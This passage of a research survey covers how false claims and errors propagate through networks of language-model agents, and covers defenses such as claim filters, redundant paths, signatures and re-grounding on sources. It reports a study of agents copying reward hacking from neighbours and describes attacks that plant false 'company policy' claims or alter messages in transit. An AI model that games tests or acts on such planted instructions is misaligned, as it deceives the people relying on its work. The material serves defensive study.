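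Asking receivers to reason step by step did not reliably help. In 60 such cases from two of the stronger models, nearly every receiver cited the relevant evidence but still followed the message. When asked which of two directors was from the United States, DeepSeek noted that the message "oddly picks" the one born in Hong Kong, then chose the same director "for consistency". A planner could likewise quote the correct figure of 40 megawatts from the filing and still plan for the 400 given in a false message.

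These experiments gave receivers exactly the evidence they needed, and every task had a short answer that a program could check. Gong and colleagues did not test whether receivers also switch in longer chains or when they write open-ended reports.

### When removing messages pays off

If another model can detect wrong messages, a developer can hide them from the receiver. But a detector also flags some correct messages, and hiding those does harm. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removing flagged messages pays off if

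precision > loss / (gain + loss),

where the gain is the improvement in accuracy from hiding a wrong message and the loss is the decline from hiding a right one. Gong and colleagues estimated both and then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector.

| | Database queries | Questions on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of upstream answers that were wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Gain from hiding a wrong message | 10.9 points | 1.7 points |
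| Loss from hiding a right message | 20.7 points | 25.4 points |
| Precision needed | 66% | 94% |
| Precision of the detector | 92% | 35% |

As the formula predicts, hiding the flagged messages raised accuracy on database queries from 40.0% to 46.0%. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.0%. Few messages there were wrong, so most of the detector's alarms were false. Filtering is therefore hardest to justify when the upstream agent is already reliable.

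Receivers recovered best from false messages when a warning named the wrong answer and the evidence that contradicted it. A note that the message "may contain errors" helped less, and a warning about the wrong part of the message did not help. But a system can give the specific warning only if it has already located the error.

### One misinformed agent in a group

A receiver that hears from several agents could reject a false message by taking the majority answer. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared voting with discussion in groups of three agents. They gave one, two or all three a misleading passage about the question. The agents either debated before deciding or answered independently and went with the majority.

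With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On moral judgment questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested, because the misinformed agent persuaded others that would have outvoted it. When most of the agents were misinformed, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the intended wrong answer, so these results apply to especially effective passages.

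The misinformed agent did more damage because it disagreed with its peers more often, not because it was more persuasive. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of any other dissenting agent.

A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when agents voted, without significantly hurting results when the passage was true. Gong and colleagues got a worse result from general cautions, but their cautions were meant to make receivers doubt a colleague's conclusion, whereas the one-sentence warning was meant to make misinformed agents doubt their own source.

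### The reproduction number of a false claim

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted an infectious disease model to study when a false claim spreads through a whole network. Each agent is in one of four states: it has not received the claim, it has received the claim but not repeated it, it is repeating the claim as true, or it has rejected the claim and still has the correction. An agent that receives the claim either adopts or rejects it. An agent that repeats the claim may later learn the truth, and one that has rejected it may lose the correction and become vulnerable again.

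The reproduction number R is the average number of agents that one agent persuades to repeat the claim, at a time when hardly any others are repeating it. If every agent has k neighbors,

R = kτq,

where τ is the average number of times an agent passes the claim along each link before it stops repeating it, and q is the probability that a neighbor that receives the claim goes on to repeat it. The claim tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1. Faster correction lowers τ, while checking claims before repeating them lowers q.

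In networks where some agents have more neighbors than others, the largest eigenvalue λ of the network's table of links replaces k. λ is at least the average number of neighbors and can be much larger. For example, if a lead agent exchanges messages with 31 subagents, the agents have fewer than two neighbors on average. But a false claim can go from one subagent to the lead agent and from there to any of the 31 subagents, so the number of possible paths grows by a factor of 31 every two hops, and λ is √31, or about 5.6.

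### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain an error

More neighbors increase R, but they also give each agent more answers to compare. Niu and colleagues combine the two effects in an example with 32 agents, each of which is right 65% of the time on its own. The goal is for every agent to be right 90% of the time after taking a majority of its own answer and its neighbors' answers. The majority is right 88.7% of the time with 15 neighbors and 90.1% with 16, so every agent needs at least 16 neighbors.

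Errors stay contained only if R is also below 1. In the example, τ is 0.12, so an agent passes the claim along a given link in about one of every eight episodes of repeating it. The outcome then depends on q.

| Probability q that a recipient repeats the claim | R with 16 neighbors | Networks that meet both goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | All with at least 16 neighbors per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | Those with at least 16 neighbors per agent and λ below 25 |
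| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

No network meets both goals if 16τq is 1 or more, which happens here once q reaches about 0.52. Adding links would spread the claim further, and removing them would leave agents with too few votes. If both goals can be met, R is lowest when every agent has exactly 16 neighbors.

The threshold is less sharp in practice. In simulations with 32 agents, the claim reached at least seven of them in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64, and in only 19.6% when R was 1.20. A claim with R above 1 can still die out by chance before it reaches many agents.

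The example probably makes containment look easier than it is. In many agent systems, each agent reads everything its neighbors send, so τ is closer to 1 than to 0.12. With 16 neighbors, R is then below 1 only if q is below about 6%. The 4% rate for Kimi on HotpotQA would give an R of 0.7, and the 27% rate for GPT-4o mini would give 4.3. These estimates are probably too high because they assume that one false message persuades a reader as easily among 16 messages as it does alone.

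That assumption is also the theory's main weakness. The theory treats agents as careful voters when they combine correct answers, but ignores how many neighbors contradict a false claim when one arrives. An agent that followed the majority would become harder to mislead as it gained neighbors. If one neighbor always gave the false answer, the majority's accuracy would fall from 76% to 56% with four neighbors, but only from 90% to 84% with 16. Adding links would then be safer than R suggests. The debates in Becker and colleagues' study suggest that language models fall somewhere between ignoring contradiction and following the majority, since a lone misinformed agent won over some peers but not all.

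The voting half of the calculation also assumes that agents make errors independently. If they share mistakes, 16 neighbors may not be enough, and there may be no number that is.

### When each sender's influence is fixed

More links increase R only if each new link adds exposure. Suppose instead that an agent can pass on the claim only b times in total, and divides these messages evenly among its k neighbors. Each link then carries it b/k times, so

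R = k × (b/k) × q = bq.

The number of neighbors an agent has cancels out, because an agent with 20 neighbors reaches more agents than one with five but reaches each a quarter as often. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any network in which every agent has someone to send to, however uneven the links are.

The same cancellation occurs if recipients divide a fixed amount of attention among their neighbors, because each message has less influence when there are more neighbors. The right formula for an agent system depends on how it handles messages. If software sends every message to all neighbors and they read it in full, more links mean more exposure. If agents consult one colleague at a time, or skim a long list of reports, the combined influence of their neighbors is closer to fixed.

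The number of links can still affect how far a claim spreads after it takes hold. In simulations with a fixed total and R equal to 1.2, the claim reached at least seven agents in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on how densely the agents were connected.

### A small test with language models

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 fictional questions with two possible answers. Each copy had two, four or five neighbors and a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One copy started with a false answer, which its neighbors received with a stated reliability of 0.80.

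On average, 0.67 neighbors adopted the false answer when each agent had two neighbors, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. This was a third of the neighbors in each network, so the increase came entirely from exposing more of them. In the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbors, and 33% when each had four or five.

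The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the design determined these results. It adopted the false answer only when its own source was rated below 0.80, as two of the six sources were. The average adoption rate was therefore one third, which was also the most the claim could reach on average. The experiment shows that grok-4.3 can follow numerical instructions, but not how often an agent would believe a false message without a reliability score.

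### Dense and sparse networks

In an earlier experiment, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off more directly. For *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, they started with six GPT-3.5 agents all connected to one another and removed links at random until only a chain remained. They tested each network on multiple-choice questions. They made one agent answer incorrectly on questions the group normally got right, or correctly on questions the group normally got wrong, and checked whether the group's final answer changed.

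Injected errors and injected correct answers both had more influence in dense networks. An error had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully connected network, and a correct answer had 10.5% more effect in the fully connected network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at moderate density.

The benefit was modest, however. When Shen and colleagues later tested standard networks of GPT-4o agents on the same kind of questions, a random network scored 84.3%, a chain 83.0%, and a fully connected network 82.4%. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may also follow wrong answers at a different rate. The results support the idea that links between agents spread both insights and errors, but the best density for six GPT-3.5 agents is a poor guide to the best density for another system.

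### Cascades in agent frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a false claim through six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They gave the first agent an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent eventually did in five of the six frameworks, including some with agents assigned to review the work.

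Their model resembles that of Niu and colleagues. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim passes it along each outgoing link with probability β, and drops it with probability r. The claim initially grows if

βλ > r.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their data, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while r never exceeded 0.025. Agents almost never abandoned the claim once they had adopted it, so nearly any network with loops would be above the threshold. A one-way chain has no loops, so its λ is 0, yet a false claim can still reach the last agent. The condition therefore cannot show that a chain is safe.

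How far a false claim spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two frameworks with a central agent, a claim that began there reached every agent. When it began with a subordinate agent, the central agent usually stopped it, and the infection rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

How the claim entered the system also mattered. In the cascade experiment, it was part of the first agent's system instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, but presenting it as company policy raised its success rate to between 85% and 100% in five of the frameworks. This is consistent with the finding that source labels had little effect, because a claim about company policy looks like a rule the receiver must follow, while a message labeled as a teammate's draft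 is open to disagreement.

### Filtering claims instead of messages

Xie and colleagues then built a filter that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, the filter lets it through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. The filter treats the remaining claims as uncertain and has three settings for handling them. The lightest labels them as unverified and forwards them, the middle one checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all.

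| Method | Final output free of the false claim | Usable output free of the false claim | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim filter, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim filter, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim filter, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

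The guardrail often kept the false claim out by stopping the agents from finishing the task. The filter acted on individual claims, so it preserved more of the useful content, which also makes a false alarm less harmful.

When Xie and colleagues let the filter identify false claims but not block them, only 3% of final outputs were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no filter. When they did not split messages into claims, 40% were free of it, but the results varied widely between runs.

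Some results were weaker than the average. In one framework, the cheapest setting blocked only 58% of false claims presented as company policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built, so a filter could not confirm, for example, the capacity of an obscure substation unless someone had added the relevant filing.

### Claims that outlast their source

In the models above, an agent that stops repeating a claim stops spreading it, but a claim in stored text can keep spreading after that. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, gave agents private memories and a shared collection of web pages that they could search and add to. Some agents promoted one of 540 invented claims, while the others judged it for themselves. Agents that accepted a claim published articles supporting it, which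 others could later find and mistake for independent evidence.

Acceptance among the other agents reached as high as 96%. The arrangement of links affected how fast claims spread, although any agent could also find the articles by searching. Acceptance barely declined after the promoters left, because the articles and memories remained. In the reproduction number, a stored article keeps τ high after its author stops promoting it.

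Corrections aimed at the specific false claim worked better than general precautions taken in advance. These corrections reduced acceptance of the claim from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it. A developer who removes a faulty agent therefore also has to find and correct what it wrote and anything other agents derived from it.

### When a behavior spreads

Agents can also copy what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to satisfy the test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

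The agents there copied a behavior, not a factual claim. A neighbor's code showed them a method that actually passed the test, so the 44% is not an estimate of how often they would believe a false capacity figure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the neighbor's influence, since agents working on a problem that invites cheating may both cheat more and have more neighbors who cheat. But in a separate experiment that varied only what the same model saw, seeing one accepted cheat in a shared record raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

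Labeling a cheat as rejected gave limited protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the large networks pointed out the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. *Mind Viruses* reports that self-propagating ideas also failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

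## Relays that alter messages deliberately

Unlike an agent that repeats a false claim by mistake, an attacker who controls a relay can choose which fact to change and can tell different recipients different things. The relay's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Testing the relay beforehand may not help, since the attacker can relay every test message unchanged.

Corrupted relays can also coordinate. If three honest relays each independently misreport a yes-or-no fact 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time. An attacker who controls two of the three can make the vote wrong whenever they want. With control of just one, the attacker can still make it wrong about 10% of the time, because both honest relays then have to be right. Adding two more honest relays lowers that to 1.4%.

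The attacker may control a link between agents instead of an agent. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) illustrates this with three agents writing a biography. One agent correctly writes that a job ended in 2016, but an attacker changes the date to 2015 on its way to the others. In the next round the first agent still has the right date and the other two have the wrong one, so replacing the first agent would not help.

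Researchers call arbitrary misbehavior of this kind a Byzantine fault, after the Byzantine generals problem. The classical theorems about these faults limit only the number of corrupted relays, f, and assume nothing about error rates. They establish what an honest agent can still be sure of in the worst case.

### Paths around a corrupted relay

If every path from the source to the planner passes through a corrupted relay, the attacker can block the message or, if messages are unsigned, replace every copy with the same forgery. One corrupted relay is enough in a chain, as is a corrupted lead agent in a team whose members communicate only through it.

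Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, shows that an honest source needs 2f + 1 disjoint paths to get a message past f corrupted relays. Disjoint paths share no relays, so f corrupted relays can spoil at most f of them. With 2f + 1 paths, at least f + 1 copies arrive intact and at most f are false, so the planner can accept the value that arrives on at least f + 1 paths. With only 2f paths, half the copies might give 40 megawatts and the other half 400, and the planner could not tell which value was correct.

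The planner needs three disjoint paths to handle one corrupted relay. With two, it could tell that something was wrong but not which copy was false. If f relays are corrupted, f + 1 disjoint paths are enough to detect tampering, because at least one path is honest and any false copy would disagree with the honest one.

The planner also has to know which route each copy took. Otherwise a corrupted relay could send several forgeries and pretend they took different routes. In Dolev's scheme, every honest relay adds the name of the neighbor that gave it the message. A corrupted relay can invent the earlier part of a route, but the next honest agent records which relay sent the forgery, so all of that relay's forgeries carry its name.

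The number of disjoint paths depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. By Menger's theorem, any two agents have at least that many disjoint paths between them. A ring of a hundred agents has a connectivity of only two, so it cannot guarantee delivery between all its members if even one is corrupted. A tree has a connectivity of one, so every agent below a corrupted relay depends on that relay, however wide the tree's fan-out.

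### When the source itself may be corrupted

A corrupted source can send each recipient a different message, so the recipients have to compare what they received. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three processors cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement this way if one of them is faulty, although engineers had generally assumed they could.

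Suppose a lead agent tells two planners, A and B, whether the utility has finished its study. A hears "finished", but B reports hearing "not finished". Either B is lying, or the lead agent gave them different answers. If B is lying, A must accept the honest lead agent's answer. A can't tell the two cases apart, so A has to accept "finished" in both. But if the lead agent is lying, B is honest and must accept "not finished" for the same reason, so the two honest planners disagree.

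Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such procedures are often wrong, and refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. They then extend the three-agent result to larger groups. If 3f agents could reach agreement with f of them corrupted, three agents could each simulate f of them and so reach agreement with one corrupted, which is impossible. Agreement without signatures therefore requires more than 3f agents.

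Four agents are enough when at most one is corrupted (f = 1). The lead agent sends its answer to three planners, each planner forwards the answer it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If one planner is corrupted, each honest planner still has two correct reports. If the lead agent is corrupted, all the planners are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion.

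This procedure takes nine messages. The general version takes f + 1 rounds, with 156 messages when two of seven agents are corrupted and 3,609 when three of ten are. Dolev proved that the network's connectivity must also be greater than 2f, and that the two conditions together are sufficient.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses only 2f + 1 agents because it assumes that model errors are not malicious. That number can also be enough when some agents are malicious, if trusted software collects the answers and the f + 1 honest agents all give the same correct one. The software receives one answer from each agent, so no agent can give it conflicting answers. A larger group is needed when the agents must agree among themselves.

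### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce for a given message but anyone can check. If a relay alters the message, the check fails. The planner can then discard forgeries, so one honest path is enough to deliver an authentic message.

Signatures also solve the two planners' problem. Each planner forwards the lead agent's signed answer to the other. If the lead agent signed both "finished" and "not finished", both planners see the contradiction and can fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that this approach works with any number of corrupted agents, as long as the honest ones can reach each other through honest agents.

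| Goal | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an altered message | f + 1 disjoint paths | One path |
| Deliver an honest source's message | 2f + 1 disjoint paths | One honest path |
| Make honest agents agree, even if the source is corrupted | More than 3f agents, and connectivity above 2f | Honest agents connected to each other |

A signature can't make a relay forward a message, and it can't stop a relay from resending an old one, such as last year's signed capacity estimate. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which deals with intermediaries between agents and the companies that run their models, describes a defense that ties each encrypted message to one session and turn.

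### Signatures on rewritten text

A signature covers a message's exact text, so it stops matching when a language model relay rewords the message. If a relay changes "about 40 megawatts" to "roughly 40 megawatts", the planner can't use the utility's signature to distinguish this harmless paraphrase from a forgery. The relay can sign its own version, but that proves only that the relay wrote it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defense for robots controlled by language models, avoids the problem by having the operator sign a structured form of each mission, which always has the same encoding. The original request in ordinary language serves only to explain the mission to people.

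*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested signatures on handoffs between agents. An orchestrator read a request containing two mandatory requirements. For each, it recorded an exact quotation and a rule that software could check, and software signed the list. Two workers made proposals, a third agent combined them into a decision, and software checked the decision against the list before the system acted. For comparison, the researchers ran the same system with an unsigned list, and a simpler system that passed the requirements along as JSON without checking the decision.

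The table shows how often each system acted on a decision that violated an original requirement after an intermediary had altered the handoff.

| Model | JSON, no check | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |

Checking decisions against an unsigned list gave little protection, because the software enforced the altered requirement. The signed system never acted on an altered list, but it also never completed a task under this attack. It refused to act in 78% to 100% of runs, and the remaining runs failed for other reasons. The list's only path to its readers was corrupted, so the signature could only expose the forgery. A second, uncorrupted path could have delivered the original list.

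In the tests with Qwen3-8B, software rejected only 2.1% of the signed lists after an honest language model relay compressed the handoff to at most 120 words. The lists were short and had a fixed structure, which the relay had been told to keep. A relay that rewrote a signed list as prose would invalidate the signature every time.

A signature also doesn't prove that a message is true. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who interfered with the request before the orchestrator wrote its list. The share of runs in which the signed system violated a requirement rose from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b. In every violation under attack, software had signed a list that was already wrong. Extra checks before signing stopped all of these violations but also refused 11% to 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. This result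 is optimistic because the researchers based some of the checks on the wording of the attacks.

In the substation example, a research agent's signature on a note saying "400 megawatts" proves only that the research agent sent that note. The utility's signature on the filing would prove that the figure came from the utility, though the utility could have mistyped it. Developers may also have to add message signatures themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, the Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard for agent communication, supports signatures on the cards that describe agents but has no fields for protecting messages.

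### The same weakness on every path

Counting disjoint paths works only if the attacker controls at most f relays. That is a reasonable assumption when the attacker must corrupt each relay separately. But if all the relays run the same model, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

When Chen and colleagues tested interference before signing, gpt-oss-20b wrote a corrupted list every time. If three relays running that model had read the same request, they would probably all have sent false lists, and a planner could have received three that matched over disjoint paths. Using models from different developers would not necessarily have prevented this, because even Qwen3-8B, the most resistant model in the study, wrote a corrupted list in 62.5% of cases.

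The number of corrupted agents can also grow during a task. Dolev's argument about paths can still apply to language models, although *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this growth, and from the models' randomness, that classical guarantees do not. The argument requires only that no more than f paths deliver a false message, so the agents don't have to be predictable, and ordinary software can forward text exactly. But if honest relays rewrite the text, each accidental error also counts toward f, so a designer has to allow for these errors as well as the attacker's relays.

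### Teams with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much one bad agent harms a team. They tested six existing systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation, and judging which of two texts was better. In each system, they made one agent a source of subtle errors without warning the others.

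| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the task and a higher-level agent oversees them | 5.5 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the higher-level agent, which saw several answers to the same question. If so, the benefit came from redundancy, and a hierarchy whose members all work on different questions would not gain it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming. A faulty agent lowered performance by an average of 22.6 points in programming, compared with 4.7 in translation.

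The faulty agent in these comparisons was never the one in charge. Corrupting agents that assigned work to others did more damage. In one linear system, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

Adding errors to a message sometimes reduced the harm it did. In three systems, raising the share of altered lines in a faulty message from 40% to 60% improved the final program, because other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Code that looked correct but did the wrong thing caused larger losses than code with obvious syntax errors. An attacker who makes one plausible change can therefore be more dangerous than a relay that garbles half its message.

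Two defenses recovered most of the loss. The researchers told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a programming team arranged as a linear chain, a faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two defenses together raised it to 75.0. But every message passes through the inspector, so an attacker who controlled it could alter any of them.

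### Getting language models to agree

The theorems prove that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, but not that language models will follow one when a prompt asks them to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. Without any corrupted agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs and in 59.1% when they said that some might be present.

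Berdoz and colleagues added one to four corrupted agents to eight honest ones. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result. This test was easier than the classical problem because the corrupted agents had to send everyone the same message.

A simple filter can make agreement much more reliable. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a small Llama model. With two corrupted agents added, the group was far larger than the seven agents that theory requires, but in one set of ten trials the honest agents agreed only once. When software removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. The filter also worked when it removed six numbers from each end although at most four agents were corrupted, so a designer needs only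 an upper limit on the number of corrupted agents.

The filter works because every number that survives lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If a corrupted agent's number survives, the filter has removed f numbers at least as high. At most f − 1 of those can come from other corrupted agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies at the low end.

A false number within the range of honest estimates can still do damage. If honest agents estimate the substation's capacity at 36 to 44 megawatts, a false report of 37 may survive the filter, and a planner that relied on it would wrongly reject a 38-megawatt facility. Anand and Pappas's corrupted agents pushed toward the extremes, where the filter removes numbers most easily. Their agents also had no reason to prefer one number to another, so the experiment measured agreement rather than fidelity.

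Recipients can't remove the highest and lowest values from text, so they need another way to rank messages. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Their teams had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. When recipients relied on the senders' stated confidence, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% in a fully connected team. When each recipient scored the answers itself and ignored up to three that it rated below its own, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.3% with the senders' stated confidence and rose from 53.7% to 54.1% with the recipients' own scores.

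The second method kept the adversary from doing harm but added little to what the agents could do alone. It also depends on recipients being able to judge the answers. They could check the answer to a mathematics problem by working through it, but a planner without the filing has no comparable way to check whether a substation can take 40 megawatts or 400.

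## Going back to the source

The most direct way to protect a planner from bad messages about the filing is to let it read the filing. Re-grounding means giving a later agent the original source as well as its predecessor's message.

The data processing inequality assumes that each message is the only route from the source to the next relay. If the twelfth relay opens the filing, it has another. Write R for what it reads there. Then

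I(S; X<sub>12</sub>) ≤ I(S; X<sub>11</sub>, R),

so the twelfth message can reveal as much about the source as the eleventh message and the new reading do together. If the relay takes the capacity from the filing, the mistakes of the first eleven hops no longer matter. The survival formulas still hold, but k now counts hops since the last reading. A relay 20 hops from the source and three hops from the last reading is as reliable as the third relay in a plain chain.

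This assumes that the relay follows the filing. It still has its predecessor's message and may follow that instead, so only experiments can show how much re-grounding helps language models.

### Showing the problem to later stages

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how well re-grounding repairs a known error. Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extracted the quantities, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. The first stage read the problem, and a program then added a false step and a wrong answer to that stage's message. The researchers also showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the stage that received the altered message. They used 120 problems and four open models.

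| Model | Altered message, problem hidden | Altered, problem shown to one later stage | Altered, problem shown to all three | Unaltered message, problem hidden | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 25.8% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 51.7% |

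Showing the problem to all three later stages raised accuracy by 23 to 39 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, the main model in the study, the first stage shown the problem accounted for 32.5 of the 39.2 points and added only about 60 tokens to a run of 918. The second stage added 6.7 points and the third added none. Once one stage has replaced the false figure, the next stage receives a better message and gains less from seeing the problem.

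Re-grounding helped because it showed the model the words of the problem, not because it made the prompt longer. When the researchers replaced every word with a blank, Qwen3-14B scored 19%, about the same as with no re-grounding. It scored 23% with a quarter of the words visible, 38% with half and 48% with three quarters. Giving each stage all the earlier messages, but not the problem, left accuracy at about 22%, because those messages contained the same false step.

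Part of the gain was unrelated to the planted error. Even without the error, showing the later stages the problem raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 86.7%, because the pipeline was already losing information. Seeing the problem did not improve Phi-4's accuracy when the messages were intact, so its 39-point gain came from repairing the damage from the error.

Recovery was also incomplete. Even when all three later stages were given the problem, Qwen3-14B scored 60.0% with the altered message and 86.7% without it, so the false message evidently still had some influence. The prompts may have contributed, because they still included a line stating that each stage did not have the original problem.

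A single call that read the problem and answered it beat the unaltered pipeline on three of the four models. On Phi-4 the difference was not statistically significant. A three-stage pipeline did better than the four-stage one, but only matched the single call. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend re-grounding to teams that need a pipeline for some other reason, such as tools or policies that one call can't handle. Their evidence covers small models, one kind of planted error, and problems whose answers a program can check.

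### Reviewers need the source too

Developers often add a reviewing agent instead of changing what the other agents can see. Bu and colleagues tested this with an inspector that checked the pipeline's messages. Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed at 20.8% when the inspector could not see the original problem and rose to 81.7% when it could. On unaltered pipelines, the inspector without the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

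The final check in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline failed for a similar reason. The reviewer had no source documents, so it could check only whether the report was consistent with itself. It reduced the share of planted errors that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%.

Ao and colleagues found the same in a small experiment with eight scheduling problems. A planner that had only short reports from specialists got five right, and so did a reviewer that reread the same reports. A reviewer that could open the underlying records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. The researchers calculated the best decision each set of reports allowed, and the planner had already made it every time, so rereading could not have helped.

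Access to the source does not guarantee that an agent uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that in 90% of them the agents never used available evidence against the error. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, receivers cited the right evidence but still followed a false message. It is safer to have one agent read the filing without seeing the chain's message, so that a false message can't influence its reading, and then have ordinary software compare the agent's figure with the one in the message.

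### Writing each note from the full record

The agent that writes a message can also go back to the source, even if the agent that reads it cannot. Liu tested this in small text-based games with hidden rules. Eight agents played in turn, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. In the ordinary chain, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own game. In the other version, it could also read the complete record of the earlier games.

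On the ten games where the ordinary chain lost most, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.65 points out of 5 with ordinary notes and 3.47 with notes written from the record. A single agent that played all eight times and remembered everything averaged 4.24, so writing notes from the record recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. Across all 56 games, it recovered about 60% for gpt-6.1-sol.

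The notes didn't get longer, but in the games where Liu graded them, gpt-6.1-sol's notes contained 47% of the hidden rules, up from 24%. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

The likely reason is that an observation can look useless until a later one explains it. A research agent might leave out that a factory near the substation is closing because it does not know that the factory uses 30 megawatts. Another agent that learns this later can connect the two facts only if the record still includes the first. Keeping the record takes storage and gives each writer more to read, but the next agent's message stays short.

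### Reports that make the next reading short

Rereading every record takes a lot of work, so a good message should reduce how much the recipient still has to read. Ao and colleagues prove that two reports of equal length and accuracy can differ greatly in how much reading they save.

Suppose two providers must offer the same time slot, out of 100 numbered 00 to 99. A different specialist knows each provider's slot, and each specialist may send only one digit. If both send the first digit and both digits are 4, ten slots could still match, and confirming or ruling out a match may take ten checks. If one sends the first digit, 4, and the other sends the second, 7, only slot 47 can match, and two checks are enough to find out whether it does. Each specialist sends one correct digit in both cases, so testing the reports separately would give the two designs the same score.

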